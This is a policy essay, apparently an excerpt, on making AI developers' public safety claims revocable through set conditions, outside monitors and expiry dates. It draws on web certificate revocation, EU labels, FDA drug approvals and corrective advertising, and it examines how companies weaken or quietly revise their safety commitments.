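Other developers will soon have outside auditors too. In September 2026, companies pledged in the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent auditors or evaluators. On December 3, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

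The companies will therefore choose their auditors a month before the standards are due. An auditor hired in December may not know what it will have to check, and a company can't easily judge whether the auditor has the right skills. Hiring auditors before the standards are ready may not matter much if their early work is learning how each company operates.

An auditor checking internal controls might confirm that a developer follows its procedure for reviewing safety tests, even though a safety claim on the developer's website is out of date. To help with revocation, the auditor would need a list of the company's public safety claims and the conditions attached to each, and permission to announce when a condition has been met. Financial auditors do something similar when they decline to approve a company's accounts, which investors notice even if they never see the underlying records.

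The accord is voluntary, so a company could presumably leave it. If the company's public claim named the auditor as its monitor, leaving would be more visible because the claim would lose its monitor the same day.

### Results that the hardware signs

People could rely partly on a computer chip instead of relying entirely on an evaluator. Intel, AMD, Nvidia and other manufacturers sell processors that can run a program in a protected area that the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. The chip can then sign a statement of what it ran, a process called attestation. Developers could use it to prove the result of a safety test without showing anyone the model.

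To test the filter, the testing firm would write the test program and encrypt its 300 requests so that only the protected area could read them. The developer would load the filter. The chip would hash the program and the filter, run the test, and sign the hashes together with the number of misses. Anyone could use the manufacturer's public key to check that the signature was genuine. The firm wouldn't see how the filter works, and the developer couldn't train the filter on the requests because it would never see them.

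The same method could test the browser claim without giving outsiders the model's weights. It would also produce a result quickly, in a standard form that a registry or web page could read automatically.

Attestation proves that a certain program produced a certain result from a certain model. It doesn't prove that the requests were realistic, that the program graded the responses correctly, or that customers are using the tested model. Customers could check which model they are using by comparing hashes, but only if the company also ran its public product on attested hardware. A failed attempt to build an exploit is also weak evidence that nobody else could succeed, even if the chip recorded the attempt securely.

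In 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract the signing keys from some of these chips and forge statements. The developer, or a cloud company working for it, usually has that access. Forging statements would be deliberate fraud, which is riskier for a company than choosing an easy test, but a claim about a very dangerous ability should not depend on the chip alone.

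A developer could also cheat by running the test several times and publishing the best result. If the true miss rate is 3% and the claim lapses at 10 misses, a single run with new requests has a 59% chance of staying below the threshold. With three such runs, there is a 93% chance that at least one stays below it. The testing firm should therefore issue one set of requests per week and record when it issues them, and a missing result should count as a failure.

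## Revocation by rule, by decision and by expiry

A public safety claim can end in three ways: an event named in advance occurs, an authority reviews the evidence and decides against the claim, or a set date passes without renewal. All three are already used outside AI.

| Public claim | What ends it | Deadline | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website security certificate | Its secret key leaks, or the check of who controls the site proves unreliable | 24 hours | Public list |
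| Website security certificate | It contains an error or breaks the rules for issuing it | Five days | Public list |
| EU sustainability label | The seller breaks the label scheme's requirements | None in the directive | Public terms of the scheme |
| US accelerated drug approval | The regulator decides that the evidence no longer supports it | None | Published decision |
| EU AI Act certificate | The certifying body finds that the system no longer complies | Set case by case | Notice to authorities and other certifying bodies |
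| Website security certificate | Nobody renews it | 200 days at most, falling to 47 in 2029 | Date inside the certificate |

### Website certificates and their deadlines

When a browser connects to a bank's website, it must check that it has reached the bank and not an impostor. The site presents a certificate, a file in which an issuer vouches that whoever holds a certain secret key controls that web address. Issuers and browser makers agree on common rules through the CA/Browser Forum, whose *Latest Baseline Requirements* list 16 events that oblige an issuer to revoke a certificate.

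For five of the events, including a leaked key and evidence that the issuer's check of who controls the web address was unreliable, the issuer must revoke the certificate within 24 hours. For the other 11, including misuse, inaccurate information, and any breach of the common rules or the issuer's own published policy, it should do so within 24 hours and must do so within five days. The five-day deadline dates from a CA/Browser Forum (2018) ballot proposed by a Mozilla employee.

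Anyone can report a problem. The issuer has 24 hours to investigate and send its first findings to the website's owner and the person who reported it. After revoking a certificate, the issuer has 24 hours to add it to a public list of revocations, where it must stay until its original expiry date.

The rules don't allow an issuer to mark a certificate as suspended. The filter claim still needs the "under review" status proposed earlier, because chance alone can produce a bad monthly result but plays no such part in whether a key has leaked.

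An AI company could copy most of this: the list of events, the two deadlines, the right of outsiders to complain, and the public record of revocations. It would also inherit the weakness that an issuer that investigates slowly gets more time, because the deadlines start when the issuer "obtains evidence" or "is made aware" of a problem.

### DigiCert and the customer who went to court

In July 2024 DigiCert, one of the largest issuers, found a flaw in how it checked that customers controlled their web addresses. A customer proves control by adding a random code from DigiCert to the address's public records (DigiCert, 2024). In one version of the check, the code needs an underscore in front so that it can't match a real web address, but DigiCert had left the underscore out. An unreliable check is one of the events that require revocation within 24 hours, so nobody had to show that an impostor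 had exploited the flaw.

*Delayed revocation of 1910322* (Rowley, 2024), DigiCert's incident report, counts 83,267 affected website certificates. DigiCert reported the flaw publicly at 02:17 UTC on July 29 but didn't have a list of affected certificates until 22:36. It counted the 24-hour revocation deadline from the later time, which gave it about 20 more hours. Rowley acknowledged that the rules are ambiguous about when the 24 hours start.

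Alegeus, a company that manages health benefit accounts, asked a federal court for a temporary restraining order, which a judge can issue before hearing from the other side. The court granted it about 20 hours after DigiCert's notice. According to the CA/Browser Forum's *Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (2025), the arguments for the order were that revocation would cut people off from their healthcare accounts, that a week's delay would do little harm, and that DigiCert had caused the problem. The court did not have all the contract documents. DigiCert's terms of use allowed it to revoke a certificate without notice whenever industry rules required it.

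The order covered 72 certificates, less than 0.1% of the total, but DigiCert gave every customer up to five days. Several large customers had told it that they ran critical infrastructure and could not replace their certificates in time. Until then DigiCert had refused all requests for delay, so it had kept no record of which were exceptional. Once it began accepting exceptions, customers sent so many requests that its staff couldn't sort the urgent cases from the ordinary ones. It finished revoking the website certificates on August 3.

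Google's Chrome team had told DigiCert that Chrome had no authority to grant exceptions to the shared rules, but that this delay alone would not be a reason for enforcement. This made the deadline less strict in practice than as written. DigiCert had already missed a five-day deadline that May, as it reported at the time.

An AI company that binds a claim should therefore specify in advance when the countdown to revocation starts and what exceptions apply, though it can't rule out a lawsuit to block the revocation. One critic wanted DigiCert's contracts to treat any attempt to block a revocation in court as a breach. DigiCert's lawyers replied that courts would not enforce such a term and that it could put the whole contract at risk.

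A court would have less reason to delay the revocation of an AI safety claim than that of a website's certificate. When a website has no valid certificate, its visitors see a security warning, and many of them will leave. But when a company marks its filter claim "no longer in force", the filter keeps running. A hospital whose purchasing rules require the claim might still be harmed, but it would struggle to show the immediate, irreparable damage that Alegeus described.

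### Revoking over harmless mistakes

A strict rule also applies to mistakes that endanger nobody. In 2024 Microsoft's certificate service reformatted a policy document and, through a typo, stated that its certificates lacked a technical setting they had always had. The certificates worked as intended but no longer matched the published policy, so the five-day rule applied. When an outside researcher reported the mismatch in April 2025, about 75 million of the certificates were still valid.

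Microsoft did not revoke the certificates within five days. According to Microsoft PKI Services' *Failure to Revoke in 5 Days for 1962829*, revoking them all at once would have produced revocation lists of more than 600 megabytes, too large for some of the software that checks them, so Microsoft worked in batches. By about late August it had revoked 7.6 million certificates, and another 36.9 million had expired. One commenter compared the revocation to recalling washing machines over a misprint in the manual.

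The same thing has happened to smaller issuers. In April 2026 SSL.com revoked certificates en masse over a technical deviation in how it checked web addresses, although its *Compliance Update* (2026) maintained that there was no security issue. That summer the issuer HARICA issued certificates that broke its own policy, which it had updated to follow a change in Chrome's rules, according to its *Issuance of Server TLS Certificates with id-kp-clientAuth KeyPurposeID against CP/CPS* (2026). After a second violation, CESNET's notice to affected users, *Information on HARICA Incidents* (2026), warned administrators that they had to replace even the certificates they had just renewed because of the first.

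This is a reason to base the revocation conditions for AI claims on facts that affect safety. The filter claim should lapse if the public product runs a different version from the one tested. A wrong test date on the web page should lead to a correction rather than revocation, because customers who received a revocation notice over it would take the next notice less seriously.

### Entrust and the power to stop trusting

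The certificate industry keeps its strict rule partly because issuers are poor judges of which of their own mistakes matter. In March 2024 Entrust learned that about 26,668 of its certificates lacked a required link to its policy document. Mozilla's *CA/Entrust Issues* (2024) records that Entrust at first kept issuing the faulty certificates and declined to revoke any. Entrust argued that the missing link had no effect on security and proposed changing the rule. It reversed these decisions after widespread criticism, but by May 1 it had revoked only 55% of the certificates it should have revoked within five days.

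Entrust may well have been right about the missing link. But Mozilla also lists late revocations from earlier years, and each had its own explanation, such as a customer's end-of-year freeze on system changes. If an issuer can excuse itself once because it has a good reason, it can do the same for every later revocation.

In June, Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) announced that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates, citing six years of compliance failures and unmet promises to improve. *Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation* (2024), a commentary on the Alegeus case, notes that many of these failures were late revocations. Entrust's *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement* (2024) blamed a misreading of the rules and described the later errors as "non-security related".

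To protect Entrust's existing customers, Google let certificates issued up to November 11, 2024, keep working until they expired. Chrome would show a full-page warning for later ones. Google decided to stop trusting these later certificates without a rule requiring it, since no document set how many failures would disqualify an issuer. But the possibility of such a decision gives issuers a reason to meet the 24-hour and five-day deadlines.

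AI safety claims have no equivalent of the browser, so no software warns readers if an AI company leaves a failed claim on its website. The operators of a public registry of bound claims could refuse to list any claim from a company that had ignored one of its own conditions. That penalty would be milder than Entrust's, because the company could still advertise to customers directly, whereas Entrust could not reach Chrome's users unless Chrome trusted its certificates.

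### Labels that a scheme can take back

EU law now restricts the use of sustainability labels unless someone has the power to withdraw them. *Directive (EU) 2024/825* (2024) allows a company to display such a label only if a public authority established it or it is based on a certification scheme. According to the definition reproduced in a Travalyst guidance note (2024), the scheme's requirements must be public and open to all traders on fair terms, experts must be consulted on them, and the scheme must provide for "withdrawal or suspension" of the label when a trader doesn't comply. An EU summary adds that an independent third party oversees the process.

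The rules have applied since September 27, 2026, according to the EU Retail Platform's *Updated Q&A on the Directive on empowering consumers for the green transition* (2026). They also cover products already on the market (Linklaters, 2026), so a manufacturer can't keep using a label that breaks them just because it printed the packaging earlier. National consumer authorities agreed in June on a common approach to enforcement, which *Commission welcomes common understanding by national consumer protection authorities* (European Commission, 2026) describes as fair and simple.

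Legislators could write a similar rule for AI. A badge such as "independently tested for child safety" would be lawful only if the organization that awards it had published its requirements and could revoke the badge. Regulators would not have to decide what "safe" means for every product, which is the hardest part of most proposals.

The directive is weaker on timing than the certificate rules because it sets no deadline for suspending a label and lets each scheme write its own procedure. It also targets labels, so an AI company could avoid a similar law by making the same claim in an ordinary sentence, which would fall under the general rules on misleading advertising.

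### Drugs that kept their approval

US drug regulation shows how long a claim can remain in force when an authority has to decide to end it. Under accelerated approval, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a company sell a drug for a serious condition based on a substitute measure. For a cancer drug, this might be tumor shrinkage, which is reasonably likely to predict longer survival. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients do live longer.

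Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, received accelerated approval in February 2011. In the confirmatory trial of about 1,700 women, 11.0% of those who took it gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% of those on a placebo. The manufacturer announced in March 2019 that the trial had failed. FDA staff proposed withdrawing the approval in October 2020, the company asked for a hearing, and the agency made its final decision to withdraw it in April 2023. Doctors could still prescribe Makena during the four years between the announcement and that decision.

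Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024, JAMA) found that of 46 cancer drug uses granted accelerated approval from 2013 to 2017, 10 had been withdrawn, 29 had gained full approval and 7 were still undecided. Only 20 of the 46 had shown a clinical benefit in a confirmatory trial, so the FDA must have granted some of the full approvals on other evidence. For withdrawn uses, the time from approval to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6 over the period they examined.

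Congress changed the law in December 2022 so that the FDA can require a company to have its confirmatory trial under way before approval. The company must also report on the trial's progress about every six months. The reform replaced the formal hearing with a faster procedure that still gives the company notice, a meeting and a written appeal. The FDA first completed this procedure with Pepaxto, a drug for a blood cancer, taking about seven months from proposal to final decision, compared with 30 for Makena. But Pepaxto's confirmatory trial had failed in 2021, more than two years before the withdrawal in February 2024.

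AI developers also use substitute measures, such as questions about laboratory work, to support claims about what a model could do in practice. A developer could adopt the 2022 rule by starting a stronger test before it publishes the claim and committing to a date for the results.

It would also have to decide in advance what happens if the stronger test fails. With Makena, everyone knew which trial mattered, but its failure led to a new argument rather than immediate withdrawal. Some of that argument was worthwhile, because patients and doctors wanted to know whether the drug might work for women at higher risk, and a rule that ended approval on the day of the result would have left no time to find out. An AI safety claim has less need for such a delay. Patients lose the drug when the FDA withdraws an approval, but a company that revokes a safety claim can still sell the model while it investigates.

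### Certificates under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act provides for revocation by decision. An independent testing organization called a notified body must certify some high-risk systems before they can go on sale. Under Article 44, if the body later finds that a system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate. The body must act proportionately and give reasons, and the company can appeal.

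The company can also keep its certificate by fixing the problem before a deadline that the notified body sets. This is sensible for a minor fault, but the certificate stays in force in the meantime, and customers who rely on it may not know about the problem. The notified body must report a suspension or withdrawal to the national authority and to other notified bodies. This duty, which does not cover customers, stops the company from quietly taking a rejected system to another tester.

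The act also provides for the failure of a certifier, much as Google did with Entrust. When a notified body loses its status, its properly issued certificates can remain valid for nine months if national authorities see no risk and another body takes responsibility for the systems. A company whose safety claim names an outside monitor needs a similar plan in case the monitor closes or loses its independence.

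Few of the claims discussed so far would fall under Article 44. It covers some biometric systems and AI in products such as medical devices, while the providers of most other high-risk systems do their own assessments. General-purpose models such as GPT-5.6 don't need these certificates. The certificates also expire after four or five years, depending on the type of system, which is a long time in AI.

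### Claims that lapse unless renewed

The certificate industry now relies less on revocation and more on expiry. Until March 2026, a website certificate could last up to 398 days. The limit is now 200 days and will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. Apple's Clint Wilson proposed the schedule, and 25 of the 30 participating issuers voted for it (Zacharopoulos, 2025, *Initial Vote Results on Ballot SC-081v3*). Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit issuer, already offers certificates that last 160 hours (McPherrin, 2026, *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*).

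Wilson (2025), in *Voting Period Begins*, gives two main reasons. A certificate describes the facts on the day it was issued, and the older it gets, the more likely those facts are to have changed. Revocation is also unreliable, because somebody has to notice the problem, the issuer has to act, and the visitor's browser has to check for the revocation, often by contacting another server that may be slow or unavailable. By contrast, every browser can read the expiry date in the certificate itself. ISRG, the organization behind Let's Encrypt, also says that revocation "doesn't work very well".

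The benefit is easy to estimate. Suppose a key leaks at a random moment in a certificate's life and nobody learns of the revocation. If the certificate lasts for a time $L$, the thief can use the key on average for

$$\text{average exposure} = \frac{L}{2}$$

This is 199 days for a 398-day certificate, about 23 days for a 47-day certificate and 80 hours for a 160-hour one. The industry considers a 160-hour certificate short-lived enough that issuers don't have to revoke it.

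Shortening a certificate's life achieves little if the issuer can renew it on old evidence. Wilson's schedule therefore also cuts how long an issuer can reuse its check of who controls a web address, from 398 days to 10. Under the old limits, a certificate near the end of its life could rest on a check that was 796 days old. From 2029 the maximum will be 57 days. A similar limit would stop an AI company from renewing its filter claim every month on the basis of the February test.

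The filter claim already has a form of expiry, because it lapses if no test result appears by the tenth of the month. Nobody has to prove anything against the company, so the claim ends even if the testing firm goes bankrupt, the company loses interest or a manager withholds a bad result. Expiry is also harder to block in court. Alegeus needed an order telling DigiCert to do nothing for a few days, but to save an expiring claim, a court would have to order the monitor to vouch for something it hadn't confirmed.

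Expiry also helps when the company can't reach every copy of a claim. If the claim includes its expiry date, as in "at most 1 in 100 prohibited requests gets past our filter (valid until June 30)", someone who finds it on an old slide in September can see that it has expired.

The main obstacle to short expiry periods is the time that renewal takes. A computer can renew a certificate in moments, but METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic took more than eleven weeks. A claim about a dangerous ability might have to last six months, like the Model Reports updated twice a year under the EU Code, with revocation conditions covering the time before it expires. Microsoft's experience suggests that combining expiry with revocation is worthwhile, since far more of its faulty certificates expired than it managed to revoke.

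Frequent renewal could also become a formality. A browser accepts a renewed certificate regardless of how carefully the issuer checked, and a customer who sees a safety claim marked "renewed" every month will probably accept it the same way.

### Whether a retraction reaches people

A browser checks a certificate each time someone visits the site, but people check a safety claim once, if at all, and then remember it. A parent who read in March that a chatbot was safe for children will not return to the company's website in June to see whether the claim is still in force. Even the people with the most at stake can miss a notice. In the DigiCert case, some customers never saw the email warning that their certificates were about to stop working, and others thought it was a scam.

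The best-known attempt to correct a remembered claim concerns Listerine. Its manufacturer, Warner-Lambert, had advertised the mouthwash as a remedy for colds and sore throats since 1921. The FTC found the claim false and in 1975 ordered the company to include a correction in its next $10 million or so of advertising, about a year's worth. A federal appeals court upheld most of the order in *Warner-Lambert Co. v. FTC* (1977). It accepted that ending the false advertisements would not be enough, because people would go on believing them. The court approved a test under which a correction is justified when advertising has played a substantial role in creating a false belief that persists after the advertising ends.

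The correction, "Listerine will not help prevent colds or sore throats or lessen their severity," ran in television commercials for more than a year. Wilkie, McNeill and Mazis (1984) reviewed the campaign's results in *Marketing's "Scarlet Letter"* and found that it had some effect. But afterwards, about four in ten Listerine users still reported using mouthwash against colds and sore throats.

That is a poor result for such an expensive campaign, although the correction had to counter half a century of advertising. People would have had much less time to absorb a claim published in February and revoked in May. But an AI company is unlikely to spend a year's advertising budget on a retraction, and a web banner and one email will reach far fewer people than Listerine's commercials did.

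The wording matters too. In a psychology experiment by Johnson and Seifert (1994), people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. They first read that there were paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and later read a correction that the closet had been empty. Many still blamed the paint and gas for the fire, but they did so less often if the reports also gave another cause, such as arson. People seem to give up a belief more easily when they have another to replace it.

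A retraction of the filter claim should therefore give the new figure if the company has one. "Our filter now misses about 3 in 100 prohibited requests" gives customers a figure to remember in place of 1 in 100, whereas "this claim is no longer in force" gives them no replacement. Workado made this mistake when it emailed its customers to withdraw the 98% figure without mentioning the 53% one.

### Limits on compelled correction

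The First Amendment's protection of free speech limits what the US government can make a company say. The FTC wanted Listerine's correction to begin with the words "Contrary to prior advertising", but an appeals court removed them. The court thought a confession might suit a case of deliberate deception but was not needed to correct the false belief about Listerine.

Later cases have roughly followed this approach. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed the government to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in advertising if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. In 2000, the court that had decided the Listerine case upheld a similar correction for Doan's, a painkiller whose advertisements had implied it was better than other brands for back pain. But in *National Institute of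 Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled against a California law that made pregnancy centers post notices about state services, including abortion. It held that the more lenient *Zauderer* rule did not apply, partly because abortion is a controversial topic.

A notice that 30 of 1,000 prohibited requests got past a filter in May would probably qualify as factual and uncontroversial, but a notice that the model is unsafe probably would not, since experts disagree about what level of risk is acceptable. A government that wants to require retractions would do better to require test results and dates than verdicts about safety.

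Even a lawful correction can take years if the company fights it. In 2006 a federal judge ordered the major US tobacco companies to publish statements about the dangers of smoking. They appealed repeatedly over the wording, and the statements first appeared in newspapers and on television in late 2017.

A company that binds its own claim can avoid most of this dispute by publishing the retraction text with the claim, leaving blanks for the date and the test result. The company would then have chosen the wording itself, at a time when it didn't expect to need it.

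## Who gains and who loses from binding a claim

Most companies are free to leave their claims unbound, so they will accept revocation conditions only if they gain from doing so. A customer who can't check a safety claim has reason to prefer a company that will pay if the claim fails. But the customer can learn something from that offer only if a company with a bad product wouldn't make the same one.

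*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) shows when a costly act can separate good sellers from bad ones. In one example, some workers produce work worth 1 and others produce work worth 2, but employers can't tell them apart. Education doesn't change what anyone produces, but each unit of it costs the weaker workers 1 and the stronger workers 0.5. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Weaker workers who studied would be left with 0.5, less than the 1 they would get without studying. Stronger workers who study are left with 1.25, so only they study.

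A signal of a worker's ability works because it is harder for weaker workers to send. A press conference about safety is equally easy to hold whether or not the claims are true, so customers learn very little from it. A revocation condition is riskier to accept when the claim is false, because the condition is then more likely to be met.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, was more optimistic about statements that a third party can easily verify after the sale. Suppose a seller of apples in closed boxes can't get away with a false label. A careful buyer who reads "at least six apples" will conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written seven. The buyer will assume that a box without a label contains none. Since buyers assume the worst, the seller does best by telling the whole truth.

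Grossman's result implies that customers would assume a developer with an unbound filter claim had the worst possible filter. They don't, probably because they don't know what the developer has measured and few companies bind their claims. The result also applies only to precise statements. For example, a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world reveals nothing, because it is unclear what "best" means.

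For products whose quality is hard to verify, Grossman considers warranties against something buyers can observe, such as a car breaking down. These warranties are a weaker signal if buyers don't use them, and *Warranties as Signals of Product Quality* (Golding, 1982) discusses this problem. If only one in ten eligible customers claims a refund, the company pays a tenth of what it appeared to promise. Paying the refund automatically, as in the filter example, solves this.

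### A simple model

The following model is an illustration with invented amounts. A bound claim earns a company B in extra sales each year, and revocation costs it C. Within the year, revocation strikes a sound claim with probability p and an unsound one with probability q. Binding pays for a company with a sound claim, but not for one with an unsound claim, when

$$p \times C < B < q \times C$$

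So C must be between B/q and B/p. If B is 10 and an unsound claim is almost certain to fail within the year, then q is near 1 and C must be more than 10. The upper limit depends on false alarms, calculated earlier for weekly tests of 300 requests.

| Rule for the filter claim | p | q | C must be between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke at 8 misses | 46% | Near 1 | 10 and about 22 |
| Revoke at 10 misses | 6% | Near 1 | 10 and about 180 |
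| Revoke at 10 misses, weak monitor | 6% | 0.1 | 100 and about 180 |
| Revoke at 8 misses, weak monitor | 46% | 0.1 | No value works |

A wide range matters because nobody knows exactly how much a company gains from a claim or loses if the claim is revoked. If a company thinks it would lose 15 from revocation but would actually lose 30, the first rule deters sound claims while the second still works.

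If the company's monitor catches only one unsound claim in ten, C has to exceed 100, which is ten times what the claim earns in a year. If the monitor also revokes sound claims more often than unsound ones, as in the last row, binding would attract companies whose claims are unsound.

Companies that claim less than their evidence supports gain the most from binding. If the filter's true miss rate is 0.62%, as the February test suggested, the 8-miss rule wrongly revokes the claim in only about 3.5% of years, so the company could accept a C of up to about 285. Slightly false claims are the hardest to deter. If the true miss rate is 1.5%, the 10-miss rule has about a 59% chance of revoking the claim within a year, so C would have to exceed 17 to deter it.

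The model leaves out the cost of the monitor, which the company pays even if nothing goes wrong. It also relies on customers paying more for a bound claim. They might do so for a promise that a medical chatbot is accurate, because they benefit from the accuracy. But a filter that stops people from getting help with weapons mostly protects strangers, who pay the developer nothing. Unless a law, an insurer or a large buyer requires bound claims about such filters, B could be close to zero, in which case even a developer with an excellent filter would have no commercial reason to bind its claim.

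### Staying vague

The easiest way to avoid revocation is to write a claim that no event can clearly refute. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. All twelve developers scored below 25% on stating, in terms that outsiders could verify, how much risk they would accept. For example, xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if risks were "material and unjustifiable".

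Some of this vagueness comes from ignorance. A developer that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 75% on governance, such as who makes decisions and who audits them, but only 39% on analyzing risk. So developers could describe their decision-making much better today, but for many risk thresholds nobody has yet shown how to be precise. The scores also measure what companies promise in writing, and a company may do more in practice.

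### Saying nothing

A company can also leave out the information others need to check its claim. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for public evidence that 16 companies had kept eight promises they made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. They split the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and counted only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 83% for OpenAI to 13% for Apple. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

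A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Only one of the eight promises required public reporting, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures private. Some of the 11 companies hardly develop models at all, so the promise barely applied to them. The study is better evidence that the public can't tell whether a company kept a promise that didn't require reporting.

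Companies may say even less once their claims carry legal risk. In June 2024, Canada changed its competition law to require stronger evidence for environmental claims. The Pathways Alliance, a group of large oil sands producers, responded by removing nearly everything from its website. In its November 2025 budget, the Canadian government proposed dropping some of the new rules, arguing that they created uncertainty for investors. The climate consultancy South Pole had already found in a 2022 survey of about 1,200 companies that nearly a quarter of those with science-based emissions targets did not plan to publicize them, a practice known as "greenhushing".

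It is hard to tell how much the public lost. If the missing claims were false or unsupported, the Canadian law worked as intended. But the companies in South Pole's survey had set real targets, and their silence made it harder for customers to compare them or hold them to their plans. A company might also stay quiet to avoid criticism from activists or politicians, and the survey didn't separate that motive from fear of liability.

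### Weakening the monitor

A company that runs its own monitor can lower q without changing its claim. It can test less often, choose easier requests or require stronger evidence that the condition has been met. A large C makes this more tempting, because the company has more to lose from honest monitoring.

Under earlier versions of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, a model that crossed certain capability thresholds would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause in development. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic rewrote the policy in 2026 partly because this gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. They add that under the new policy Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, with independent review only in narrow circumstances. In April 2026, Anthropic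 gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from its board, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, according to its log of policy changes (2026).

Developers sometimes report against their own interest. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its model Astra met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the first time OpenAI had put any model at that level. But meeting the threshold required stronger safeguards and did not rule out a release, so the declaration hurt OpenAI less than it would have if it had triggered a ban. This supports making the consequences moderate, since a company is more likely to admit a failure it can survive.

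A good monitor also uses a lot of computing. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of computing. A company under pressure to cut costs might reduce such monitoring without intending to hide anything.

The people who run the monitor can change too. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Customers cannot settle such a dispute, so a bound claim should name its monitor and lapse if the monitor stops reporting.

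Outside monitors reduce the problem. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve developers had promised to let external evaluators publish their findings without interference. Since then, Anthropic has given up its veto over METR's publications. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company, under rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Any of these assessors could revoke a public claim if the claim named them, though none has that job now.

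### Rewriting the condition

A company can change a condition that is about to be met. Developers revised their safety frameworks several times in 2025 and 2026. They did not always explain why, though some explanations ran to several pages.

| Date | Company | Change | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI | It may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Other developers' releases can change the risks |
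| May 2025 | Anthropic | A security standard no longer covers theft by sophisticated insiders | Described as a minor revision |
| August 2025 | xAI | Many promises changed from "would" to "may", and a commitment to outside testing of safeguards disappeared | None |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | A threshold for AI speeding up research lost its numerical example, "2x" | Its announcement said it had "sharpened" its capability levels |
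| February 2026 | Anthropic | It dropped the commitment to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable | Unclear thresholds, politics, and safeguards it could not achieve alone |

OpenAI's new clause lets it relax its requirements in response to a rival's behavior. OpenAI said that before doing so, it would confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. The clause still drew criticism at the time, Fortune (2025) reported. Such a condition is hard for customers to follow, because another company's actions can weaken their own supplier's promise.

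Anthropic (2026) gave the fullest explanation in its post on version 3.0, writing that its capability thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the question either, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Anthropic also argued that governments had moved slowly and that some safeguards it had promised for future models might be impossible without help from other companies or the state.

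It counted the old policy as a partial success because having to meet its own safety standard had pushed Anthropic to build better filters against chemical and biological misuse. The simple model omits this benefit of binding. A condition can help a company's safety staff win arguments with colleagues who want to launch sooner.

Williams and Freund at first criticized the change but later viewed it more favorably. They argue that admitting the company won't keep a promise is better than leaving the promise in place. A footnote in the old policy would also have let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors did not match them. But many readers had understood the pause commitment as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments,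 and that some now consider every developer's safety commitments worthless. If they are right, honest developers lose too, because customers will pay less for any developer's safety claims.

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments across twelve revisions of developers' frameworks to measure how common such changes are. Of 306 significant changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Developers also added 173 commitments, including 57 in Meta's 2026 revision.

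Readers often could not learn about these changes from the developer's own account of the revision. Where developers gave an account, it did not describe 64% of the changes clearly enough for a reader to know which commitment had changed and in which direction. Even when a vague mention of the general topic was counted as enough, 30% of the changes went unmentioned. Under the stricter test, accounts failed to identify 70% of weakened commitments and 52% of strengthened ones, but this gap almost disappeared under the lenient test. Developers therefore seem to mention both kinds of change about equally often but to describe weakened commitments more vaguely.

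The exact percentages deserve some caution because Zhu used Claude models for the first round of coding and for the reliability checks, and no other person coded the changes independently. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is also one of the companies in the study. But Zhu published the text before and after each change, so anyone can check the examples. In one, OpenAI replaced its commitment to "continue to enable external research and government access" with a discretionary clause on outside evaluation. OpenAI did not mention this in its twelve-item list of changes.

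Anthropic and OpenAI now publish a separate document for their legal duties in California and the EU. This can make compliance easier to check, but lets a company choose which promises to put in the document regulators read. Zhu found that Anthropic had withdrawn three earlier versions of its legal document, so readers can see a list of changes but can't compare it with the old texts.

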